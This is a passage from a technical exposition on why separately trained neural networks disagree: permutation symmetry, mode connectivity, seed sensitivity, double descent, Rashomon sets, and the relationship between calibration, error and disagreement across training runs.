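If two networks make identical mistakes, the difference between them is zero. If their mistakes are uncorrelated, the last term disappears and the difference is 2M. D'Amour and colleagues calculate that the difference is small compared with M when there are few hidden units per training case. It grows rapidly as units are added and stays close to 2M over a wide range. In that range, one network's errors are almost no help in predicting where another will err.

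D'Amour and colleagues then constructed a change in the inputs that mainly affects one chosen network. A trained network of this type responds to its inputs partly as the true function does and partly in a way specific to its own W. The researchers add the same small vector to every test input, in the direction of this second part and at right angles to the true function. The correct answers stay the same, but the chosen network's predictions all shift, and its mean squared error roughly triples. The error of a network with an independently drawn W barely changes, because its own unwanted response points mostly in another direction.

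Designing such a shift requires knowing the network's weights, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary changes in the data would do this much damage. The hidden layer is also untrained, unlike those in real networks. But the analysis shows that two models can have the same test error and very different weaknesses, and that a random draw can determine which weakness a model has. D'Amour and colleagues also found differences of this kind among full-size trained networks.

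### Different weights, same function

For the linear model, the exact fits form a single flat region in the space of weights. When all the layers of a network are trained, the loss has many low regions, many of which contain copies of the same network with its hidden units in a different order.

Matrix notation shows why this reordering, mentioned in the first section, leaves the output unchanged. Let a network compute W₂σ(W₁x), and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units of the hidden layer. If one replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, the output becomes

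W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

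Two sets of weights can look like separate solutions even when they compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and outputs their sum, which is the absolute value of x. Its input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes these weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two sets of weights, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

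Researchers measure this effect with the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)w_A + λw_B) − ½[L(w_A) + L(w_B)].

The absolute-value example shows that two networks can make identical predictions even when the barrier between them is high. *Model Merging* (2026) also points out that they can do so even when their weights are far apart. To find out whether two networks really differ, one has to compare their predictions.

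### Connected solutions that still disagree

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks. Two solutions can therefore be connected even when there is a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution. It raises the possibility that separately trained networks are all variants of one solution.

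*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the predictions of networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks had three designs and were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They classified 64%, 71% or 90% of the test images correctly, depending on the design. The weights of any two separately started networks were almost perpendicular. Reordering a network's units can also move its weights far from the original, but it leaves every prediction unchanged. These networks were not reordered copies, because their predictions differed, and they disagreed with one another much more than versions saved at different points of a single training run did.

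Fort and colleagues then built a low-loss path between two trained networks by taking points on the straight line between them and adjusting the weights at each point to reduce the training loss. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed from one end to the other. The weights of the linear model can also move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5) without raising the training loss, while the prediction for (1, 0) rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

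The disagreement was larger still on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured how much their predicted probabilities diverged. The average divergence was 0.384 between separately started networks and 0.153 between versions from a single run. It was as low as 0.034 for variants made by adding random noise to the weights of one trained network. This supports the earlier caution about sampling a Rashomon set by varying one network.

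The training data still constrain these networks considerably. Fort and colleagues derive a formula for how often two networks would disagree if their mistakes were independent. For two ten-class networks that are each right 90% of the time, the formula gives disagreement on about 19% of images. They found that even separately started networks disagree less than the formula predicts, so these networks share some of their mistakes, unlike the random-feature models, whose mistakes were nearly uncorrelated.

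The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says Fort and colleagues found that different seeds lead to distinct modes separated by high-loss barriers. The barriers exist on straight lines between the modes but not on the curved paths, and reordering alone can produce them. The measured disagreement is much better evidence than the barriers that the networks differ.

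### Matching the units of two networks

If reordering causes the barriers, undoing it should remove them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the units of most networks found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for finding such an ordering. Their fastest method pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other to make the two sets of weights as similar as possible. Reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next, so the layers cannot be matched independently, and finding the best overall pairing is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The method therefore matches one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the weights get no more similar. It usually takes seconds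 or minutes.

The matching removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. It also removed the barrier between very wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but some barrier remained at ordinary widths. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed low-loss networks by hand that no reordering can connect, so whether reordering can connect two networks depends on which solutions training tends to find.

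Later results suggest that reordering is an incomplete explanation. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that weight matching could not reduce the barriers between networks that had started from identical weights and then diverged. For two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the method found no reordering at all. The search may have failed, since nobody can check every ordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that aligning two wide networks to a third also lowers the barrier between them considerably, but pairs their units differently from a direct match. A low barrier therefore does not show that one pairing of units is the only correct one.

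Reordering a network's hidden units changes none of its predictions, so two networks that disagreed about an image before matching will still disagree afterwards, even if the match is perfect.

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained sets of five ResNet-20 networks and combined each set into an ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-100, a version of the image task with 100 classes, the individual networks were right 73.4% of the time on average and the ensembles 78.2%. Averaging five copies of the same function would not have improved accuracy, so the networks must have differed in their predictions. Matching their units leaves the gain exactly the same, so these differences remain after matching.

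Lion and colleagues also checked whether matching brings a whole set of networks into one basin, a low-loss region that contains the straight lines between its members. On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights of five unmatched networks in random proportions lowered accuracy by about 72 percentage points. The drop was 26 points when four of the networks were aligned to the fifth, and 15 when all five were aligned jointly. At this ordinary width, the networks were still far from sharing a basin.

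Networks within one basin can also disagree. Lion and colleagues took a partly trained network and continued its training several times, each time teaching it to imitate a different, separately trained network. The resulting networks all lay in one basin, and their ensemble reached 77.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost as high as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Individually, they were more accurate than the separately trained networks, at 75.3%, so combining them gained only 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the separately trained ones. They probably differed less in their predictions, but they were still different functions.

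A low loss barrier between two networks does not imply that they agree, and very wide networks show this most directly. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of two independently trained networks without matching them first. With ResNet-20 widened 32 times, the averaged network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points below that of the originals. Rescaling the network's outputs, which does not change the class it predicts, also brought the loss barrier close to zero. The researchers' explanation is that each layer's output in the averaged network is nearly proportional to the sum of the two originals' outputs at that layer. The averaged network therefore behaves like an ensemble of the two, and it can do well even if they disagree. The experiments used only fairly simple image datasets, and the effect disappeared when the researchers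 weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

The low-loss regions of deep networks also have many dimensions, like the unconstrained directions of the linear model. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) examined more than 300 versions of a small network that had branched off from shared training. Their weights varied in about as many independent directions as is possible for that number of networks. Yunis argues that the usual theoretical explanations of mode connectivity do not account for the structure of these regions.

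Some weight changes preserve a network's outputs on the available data but not necessarily elsewhere. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that such changes are possible because real inputs are highly redundant. For instance, a unit that does not receive one pixel of an image may be able to recover its value from correlated pixels. Inputs are also redundant in the two-weight model if they are always equal, because then only the sum of the weights affects the output. Models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) would agree on every such case, however many a developer collected, but would disagree once the two inputs differed.

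## What makes two training runs disagree more or less?

Training a neural network usually involves several sources of randomness, including the starting weights, the order of the training cases, and which units dropout switches off. If one source caused most of the disagreement between runs, a developer could hold it fixed and ignore the rest.

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. The networks in one pool differed only in their starting weights, in another only in the order of the data, and in a third only in the dropout selections. In another pool, all three varied. The team used small networks with two hidden layers for the three datasets that are tables of numbers, such as acoustic measurements of people saying letters of the alphabet. They used ResNet-20 for the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of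 clothing.

On the tabular datasets, the starting weights had the largest effect. For the spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.7 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, and about one point when only the data order or the dropout varied. A wider spread leaves fewer networks within a fixed distance of the best one, which explains why varying only the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets. These sets still had the highest ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two near-best networks disagree, although ambiguity tends to be higher in larger sets. When all three sources varied together, the results were close to those for starting weights alone.

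On the images, the source of randomness made little difference. The task mattered more. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but stayed mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Because the team used different types of network for tables and images, the study can't show whether the type of data affects how much the source of randomness matters.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes contradictory findings on whether starting weights or data order matters more. Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered less than starting weights when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement but fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order had the larger effect.

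### One bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that the source of randomness hardly affects how much training runs disagree. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source, reaching about 90% accuracy. On average, networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only their starting weights differed, 10.6% when only the data order did, and 10.7% when only the random cropping and flipping of the training images did. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%. The figure was still 10.5% when the only variation came from the graphics card's software library, which runs faster by not guaranteeing exactly repeatable results, although in one test the results of a single operation differed by only 0.003%.

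Varying all the sources of randomness together produced no more disagreement than varying one, so their effects don't simply add up. To find out why, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the full effect. They changed the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the training data, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by ten percentage points. By the end of training, both had an accuracy of about 90%, but they were different networks. Over 100 runs, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight, average disagreement was 10.6%, practically the same as with entirely new starting weights.

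Training amplifies a tiny difference between runs until it is about as large as a big one would have become. Any source of randomness that changes the weights early in training therefore has roughly the same effect, and combining it with other sources adds little. On ImageNet, changing one bit produced 20.6% disagreement, and all sources together produced 20.7%. In a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. The pattern was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task on which the networks were over 99% accurate, with 0.30% disagreement from one bit and 0.56% from all sources. The effect requires at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit changes to linear classifiers, no test predictions changed.

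Jordan repeated the experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. After one pass through the data, accuracy varied 25% to 40% less when only one of starting weights, data order and image alterations changed than when all three did. After 64 passes, changing any one of them produced as much variation as changing all three. In short training, slightly changing one weight made runs disagree on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for completely different seeds. This gap nearly disappeared in long training.

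This may help explain why starting weights stood out in Apicella and colleagues' results on tabular data. In the linear models of the previous section, gradient descent never changes part of the starting weights, and the order of the cases doesn't affect the result. A network whose weights move only slightly during training is close to a linear model, so its starting weights should matter more than its data order. Apicella and colleagues used a learning rate for tabular data that was one-hundredth of the rate they used for images, which is consistent with this account and with what Fort and colleagues saw at low learning rates. But Apicella and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate within either type of data, so the explanation remains a guess.

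### How early runs diverge

*The Butterfly Effect* reports that a small change to a network's weights has the most influence at the very start of training. The experiment trains a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, makes two copies, and slightly changes the weights of one. It then trains both with the same data order and other random choices, so any difference at the end must come from that change. At the very start, changing a single weight was enough to produce a high loss barrier between the finished networks. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

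Summers and Dinneen found much less difference between early and late randomness than *The Butterfly Effect* did. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the randomness vary, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when randomness varied from the start. The variation shrank only gradually as they waited longer. *The Butterfly Effect* makes one small change, whereas Summers and Dinneen let new randomness enter at every later step. The experiments also measure different outcomes, and networks with a low barrier between them can still disagree. A developer who starts several runs from a shared, partly trained network can therefore expect their weights to be more compatible, but their predictions may still differ.

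Other training choices affect how sensitive runs are to small changes, but don't remove that sensitivity. In *The Butterfly Effect*, using larger batches and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made runs more stable. Weight decay and Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, made them less stable. A wider network with fewer layers was the most stable of the variants. Combining it with the slower rise in learning rate improved stability further, but changes at the very beginning of training still led to separate solutions.

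### The interpolation threshold

Disagreement between training runs may rise or fall as models gain parameters. Linear classifiers trained twice agreed with each other, but networks with one hidden layer did not. Among larger networks, Summers and Dinneen found that disagreement fell with size. On CIFAR-10, ResNets with 6 layers disagreed on 20.0% of images, those with 14 layers on 10.7%, and those with 18 layers on 4.7%.

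Theory suggests that how much training runs disagree depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of training cases. Textbooks traditionally taught that test error falls as a model grows, because it can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to a pattern it called double descent, in which the error can fall again as the model keeps growing. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Researchers had described double descent about three decades earlier, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out, and it also occurs in linear models.

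A small linear model shows where the peak comes from. The model has two weights and two training cases, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). If both targets are 1, the only weights that fit exactly are (1, 0). If someone records the second target as 1.1 by mistake, the only weights that fit exactly are (0, 1). An error of 0.1 in one target therefore changes the prediction for the new input (1, 0) from 1 to 0.

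Adding a third weight removes most of this sensitivity. Suppose its feature equals 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Infinitely many weight settings now fit both cases, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. The same recording mistake then changes the first two weights by only 0.005 each, because the third weight adjusts for nearly all of it.

In a random-feature model, whose hidden layer stays as the random draw left it, that layer supplies the features. Near the threshold, each draw can force a different extreme fit, so two runs may disagree strongly even on exactly the same data. For this kind of model, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, calculated how much each kind of randomness adds to the average squared error:

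test error = noise variance + initialisation variance + sampling variance + bias.

Noise variance comes from random errors in the training targets, initialisation variance from the random hidden layer, and sampling variance from which cases happen to be in the training set. The bias is what remains after averaging over all of these. If the targets are free of noise, the initialisation variance directly measures disagreement between runs. Two independent runs on the same data give predictions f₁ and f₂ with the same average, so

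average of (f₁ − f₂)² = 2 × initialisation variance.

When the targets are noisy, part of the noise variance also differs from run to run, because runs with different hidden layers fit the same errors differently.

In this model, the threshold is where the number of hidden units equals the number of training cases. There, the noise and initialisation variances both grow without limit unless the developer penalises large weights. Beyond the threshold, both fall steadily as the network gets wider, while the sampling variance and the bias level off. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, divide the variance differently and attribute the peak to an interaction between sampling and initialisation, which occurs even without noise in the targets. The two accounts are compatible because the initialisation term of d'Ascoli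 and colleagues includes this interaction. Both imply that disagreement between two runs on one dataset peaks at the threshold.

### Why very wide networks agree more

The hidden layer of a random-feature model affects the fit only through how similar it makes each pair of inputs look, and that similarity is an average over the hidden units. The average depends heavily on the random draw of hidden weights when there are few units, but varies less as units are added, just as the share of heads gets closer to a half over many coin tosses. In the limit of infinite width, every draw gives the same predictor for a given dataset. D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks made almost unrelated mistakes over a wide range of widths, but this must stop being true at some width because the predictors converge.

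d'Ascoli and colleagues build on experiments by Geiger and colleagues, who argued that in trained networks, too, the variance from initialisation shrinks in inverse proportion to width. Doubling the width would then halve the variance and reduce the typical gap between two networks' outputs by about 30%. A yes-or-no prediction would differ only for cases whose score lies within that shrinking gap around the cutoff. The theory assumes that the weights barely move during training, which is often untrue of networks that learn useful features, so it needs checking against fully trained ones.

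Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measure how often two networks agree on blends of CIFAR-10 images. They treat each image as a point in the space of all possible images and take the flat plane through three of them, so each point on the plane is a blend of the three. Both networks classify 2,500 points on each of 500 such planes, and the reproducibility score is the share of points on which they agree.

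One experiment varied the width of a ResNet-18 by multiplying the number of image filters by a factor k. The standard network has k = 64, and error peaked at about k = 10. Very narrow networks agreed with one another, presumably because they can represent only a few simple patterns, but they made many mistakes. Agreement between runs broke down near k = 10, then recovered as the networks grew wider and more accurate. In a separate comparison of standard designs, the widest network was also the most reproducible.

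These scores mostly measure agreement on blended images that no camera would produce, so they don't show how often models disagree on real photographs. This is why two ordinary ResNet-18s agreed on about 84% of the points even though each classified 95% of test images correctly. The scores also depend on the training method. For ResNet-18, agreement was 80% with Adam and 87% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights around which the loss stays low. For VGG, another design, agreement was no lower with Adam than with ordinary gradient descent.

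Other researchers dispute some of the original evidence for double descent. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-analyses the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on linear regression and tree-based models, and finds that the second fall in error is caused by something other than the number of parameters, which also changes at the threshold. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) raises a similar doubt about their experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits, where the method of choosing starting weights changes at the same point. But it still finds double descent when all the networks use the same method. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent should not be expected when developers stop training early, and it generally does not appear as language models and image transformers grow.

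Somepalli and colleagues trained for 4,000 passes and saw a clear error peak only after deliberately mislabelling 20% of the training images. With clean labels, agreement still dipped near the threshold, but too slightly to produce an error peak, so the dip is probably a minor concern in ordinary practice. Wide networks also agreed more in ordinary training, and this greater agreement does not depend on a peak.

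A very wide network has more good solutions available, but separate training runs tend to arrive at similar ones, so more parameters do not always mean more disagreement between runs. More parameters can still enlarge the Rashomon set, and with it ambiguity, if the cutoff for a good model is a fixed error rate.

### Noise and the choice of tolerance

Mislabelled training data can increase disagreement in two ways. A network that fits a mislabelled image must give the wrong answer in a region around it, which may include correctly labelled neighbours. The network may also become erratic in places where fitting the training images doesn't require it. Somepalli and colleagues found that this erratic behaviour matters more. Near the threshold, the planes broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run. In wider networks, the regions around mislabelled images grew, but test error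 fell because the unnecessary fragments disappeared.

Noise also affects how many good models exist. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Semenova and colleagues (2023), who found that noisier data tend to enlarge the Rashomon set. A simple calculation shows why. Among loan applicants with the same record, let p be the share with the more common outcome. Predicting that outcome is wrong for a share 1 − p of them, and predicting the opposite is wrong for a share p. Switching the prediction therefore adds

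p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

errors per applicant. If p is 90%, each switch costs 0.8 errors on average, so a tolerance of one percentage point lets a model switch the predictions of 1.25% of all applicants. If p is 55%, the cost is 0.1 and the same tolerance covers 10% of applicants. If the outcome is a coin toss, switching costs nothing.

In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that more overlap between the classes reduces multiplicity. They compare different versions of a dataset for one task, such as those a bank would get by filling in missing incomes in different ways, and they use the same error threshold to define a good model in every version. Suppose the threshold is 12%. If the best model errs on 8% of applicants in one version, other models can be up to four points worse and still qualify. If repayers and defaulters are harder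 to tell apart in another version, so that the best model errs on 11%, other models can be at most one point worse.

The proof compares two datasets, A and B, that differ in a single record. Suppose every good model has at least as high a loss on A's version of that record as on B's. The other records are identical, so no good model has a higher total loss on B than on A. Every model that meets the threshold on A therefore meets it on B, which means B's Rashomon set contains A's. Since removing models cannot raise ambiguity, A has the same ambiguity as B or less. The argument fails if some good models have a higher loss on A's version and others on B's, as may happen when both versions lie near the decision boundary. For datasets that differ in many records, the result is a conjecture, though the paper's experiments support it.

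Each conclusion is correct under its own definition of a good model. Semenova and colleagues compare different tasks, each with its own tolerance, whereas Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi argue that the standard for one task should not change because a developer cleaned the data differently. That seems reasonable, but under a fixed threshold, multiplicity can also fall because the models got worse. If bad processing raises the best achievable error to 13%, no model meets the 12% threshold and multiplicity disappears, although the bank is worse off and may still deploy one. A fall in multiplicity under a fixed threshold is therefore an improvement only if enough accurate models remain.

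Such choices can have a large effect. On data for predicting people's incomes, multiplicity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on the method used to fill in missing values. Some of the methods were designed specifically to raise or lower multiplicity, so this range shows how much influence a developer could have, and choosing between standard methods might matter less. The methods had more influence when more data was missing.

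### More data, or one record fewer

A larger training set can make runs disagree more. In the theory of d'Ascoli and colleagues, a random-feature network with 2,000 hidden units is well past the threshold with 500 training cases and exactly at the threshold with 2,000. Without a penalty on large weights, adding the other 1,500 cases would increase the disagreement between two runs. Far more data would take the network to the other side of the threshold, where the variance falls again.

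As a network gets wider, the variance from initialisation disappears, but the variance from sampling the training data remains. Two banks that trained extremely wide networks on the same records would therefore get nearly the same predictions, but their predictions could still conflict if each bank used its own sample of past applicants. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues that fixed the starting weights and varied the data sample, agreement again broke down near the threshold.

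Removing a single training record hardly changes the Rashomon set. With 10,000 records, it can change any model's error rate by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so only models very close to the threshold can enter or leave. But it may lead training to a very different model in the set. Leaving out one record alters at least one training step, and by the reasoning of Summers and Dinneen, any early change to the weights can grow as training continues. After a long training run, we should therefore expect the new network to disagree with the old one about as much as a network trained from a new seed would.

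Variation between training runs makes it hard to tell how a particular record affected a model's predictions. Suppose a lender deletes one customer's data, retrains its network, and finds that another applicant's result has changed. The deleted record may have contained nothing relevant to that applicant, since a one-bit change to a starting weight could have caused the same change. To measure the record's influence, the lender would have to train many networks with it and many without it, then compare the averages. The problem is much smaller for a linear classifier with a single best solution, because retraining on the same data gives the same model.

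### Does greater accuracy bring more disagreement?

Black and colleagues argue that making models more accurate can increase multiplicity. They start from the standard division of error into bias, variance and noise. A more complex model has less bias, because its average prediction can follow the real pattern more closely, but it has more variance, because its predictions are more sensitive to arbitrary details of training. If a share q of training runs predict that an applicant will repay, the variance of the yes-or-no prediction is q(1 − q), and the probability that two runs disagree is twice that. So if developers gain accuracy by using more complex models, and those models have higher variance, disagreement should rise.

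Two models with error rate R can disagree on at most a share 2R of cases, so greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement. Black and colleagues give the example of a linear model that is about 75% accurate and a more complex one that reaches 92%. The maximum is 50% for the first and 16% for the second. However, the linear model's actual disagreement may be far below its maximum. If its training has a single best solution, repeated runs on the same data agree completely. Replacing it with the complex model could then raise disagreement between runs from zero to, say, 10%, even though the maximum is lower.

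Black and colleagues also prove that models must converge as their error approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve, provided that outcomes are more predictable than coin tosses. This is because each departure from the best possible prediction makes an error more likely. If every person's more likely outcome has a probability of at least 80%, predicting the other outcome raises the chance of error by at least 60 percentage points. A model within one percentage point of the lowest possible error can therefore depart from the best predictions for at most 1.7% of people, and two such models can disagree on at most 3.3%. Black and colleagues say that models in practice are far enough from the lowest possible error to leave plenty of room for multiplicity.

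The weak point in their argument is the assumption that variance increases with complexity. This is true when a developer moves from a linear classifier to a small network, and as models approach the interpolation threshold, but not for the wide networks described above, whose variance fell as they grew.

For networks trained with random seeds, there is also a more direct link between error and disagreement, which Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021 and which Jordan proves in a simpler way. It requires the training procedure to be calibrated across runs. That means that if 70% of runs predict repayment for each applicant in some group, 70% of that group do repay. In general, for applicants whom a share q of runs predict will repay, a randomly chosen run is wrong in two situations. It predicts repayment for someone who defaults, with probability q(1 − q), or it predicts default for someone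 who repays, with probability (1 − q)q. Its error rate is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is also the rate at which two runs disagree. Averaged over all applicants, disagreement equals error, and any improvement in accuracy reduces disagreement by the same amount.

The linear classifier with a single best solution is not calibrated in this sense. Its runs agree on every applicant, so to be calibrated it would have to be right every time, but it misclassifies a quarter of them. Moving from that classifier to a calibrated network with an 8% error rate would raise disagreement from zero to 8%, as Black and colleagues predict. Further gains in accuracy would lower disagreement, as long as the network stayed calibrated.

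Real networks satisfy the calibration condition only roughly. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the 14-layer ResNets were wrong about 10.0% of CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on 10.7%, so the two rates were nearly equal. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 0.86% and the disagreement rate was 0.56%. On ImageNet, the networks were wrong about 28.1% of images but disagreed on only 20.7%, so they shared more of their mistakes than they would have if the condition held.

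## Are the differences between runs more than noise?

Two networks trained with different seeds can disagree about a tenth of all images and still be equally accurate. If one of them scores a point higher on a test, a developer needs to know whether it is a better network or whether the test happened to contain more images that it gets right. An applicant or a patient needs to know whether another seed would have changed their result. Evidence that two networks are equally accurate may reassure the developer, but the networks could still disagree about that person's case.

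### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Some runs exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer mistakes than average. A gain of that size once looked important because the two leading methods on this benchmark were less than a point apart for most of its history.

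To find out whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan divided the test images into two halves of 5,000. A better network should do well on both. After short training, the networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. But after 64 passes, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

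A fully trained network's mistakes on different images are almost unrelated. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the figure expected under independence.

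A run's test score therefore behaves like the result of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own bias. If a share εᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, and there are n images, independent mistakes give the test error a variance of

(1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for 64 passes, and Jordan measured 0.149. It predicts 0.22 for 4 passes, but Jordan measured 0.56, so some of those networks must really have been better than others.

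The excess over the prediction is an estimate of how much the networks differ in true accuracy, which is their accuracy on the whole population of images that the test set came from. The standard deviation of true accuracy was about 0.52 points after 4 passes and 0.033 points after 64. A fully trained network that beats another by one point on the test set should therefore be at most very slightly better on new images of the same kind.

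This result depends on stable training. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate, the spread in test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. The differences were much larger for BERT-Large, a language model that Jordan fine-tuned (trained further) 1,000 times on a new task with only 3,668 examples. The standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. With BERT-Large, a seed that does well on one test set is more likely to do well on another.

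### Why disagreement is close to the error rate

Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks can be equally accurate and still make errors on different images. If a run misclassifies image i with probability εᵢ, the probability that exactly one of two runs classifies it correctly is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The predicted spread of 0.145 points implies that this happens on about 4.2% of images on average, which is not far below the networks' error rate of 5.6%.

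Other researchers had already noticed that disagreement and error rates tend to be close. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of models on separate samples of data. The disagreement rate was usually about equal to the error rate, although it could have been anything up to twice as high. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on identical data. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When the two networks had separate training data, they were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

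If the relationship is reliable, it can be used to estimate error without knowing the correct answers. A hospital could run two networks on new scans and estimate their error rate from how often they disagree, before any doctor had made a diagnosis.

Jiang and colleagues explain the relationship by calibration across runs, the condition introduced at the end of the previous section. Take 100 applicants for each of whom 70% of runs predict repayment. If the runs are jointly calibrated, 70 of these applicants do repay. A randomly chosen run has a 30% chance of being wrong about each person who repays and a 70% chance of being wrong about each person who defaults. On average it makes

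70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 42 mistakes.

Two runs disagree about any one of these applicants with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, so they disagree about 42 of the 100 on average. Both figures match the formula from the previous section, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of runs that predict repayment.

With more than two classes, the error and the disagreement both become Σ q_c(1 − q_c), where q_c is the share of runs that predict class c. In effect, calibration makes the correct answers statistically indistinguishable from the predictions of one more run, so a network's predictions differ from the correct answers as often as they differ from another network's predictions.

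The equality holds for groups but not for individuals. In the example, the error rate is 30% for the applicants who repay and 70% for those who default, while the disagreement rate is 42% for both. Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simpler explanation, in which every image is either so easy that all networks classify it correctly or so hard that each one predicts at random. Error and disagreement would then match for every image. But they found many images with more disagreement than error and many with less, and the differences roughly cancelled.

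Jordan shows that calibration also makes some variation in test scores inevitable. If there are two classes and all runs have the same true accuracy, the variance of the test error is the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. This formula closely matched the variation measured in 511 two-class tasks made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes in different ways. If a bank's calibrated model errs on 10% of applicants, its error rate on a test of 1,000 people would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across runs, so a one-point gap between two seeds would be unremarkable.

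On this account, disagreement is the part of ordinary error that shows up when runs are compared, and no seed is better than the rest. But the variation between runs still adds mistakes. Among the 100 applicants above, a single run makes 42 mistakes on average, whereas using the majority prediction for each applicant, which is always repayment, would produce 30.

### When the runs are not calibrated

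The argument fails if the runs share mistakes, because two networks that are wrong in the same way do not disagree. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) tested the calibration assumption with 25 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They used the CIFAR-10 test set and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse on both datasets as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, so the assumption is least reliable where a warning about errors would be most useful.

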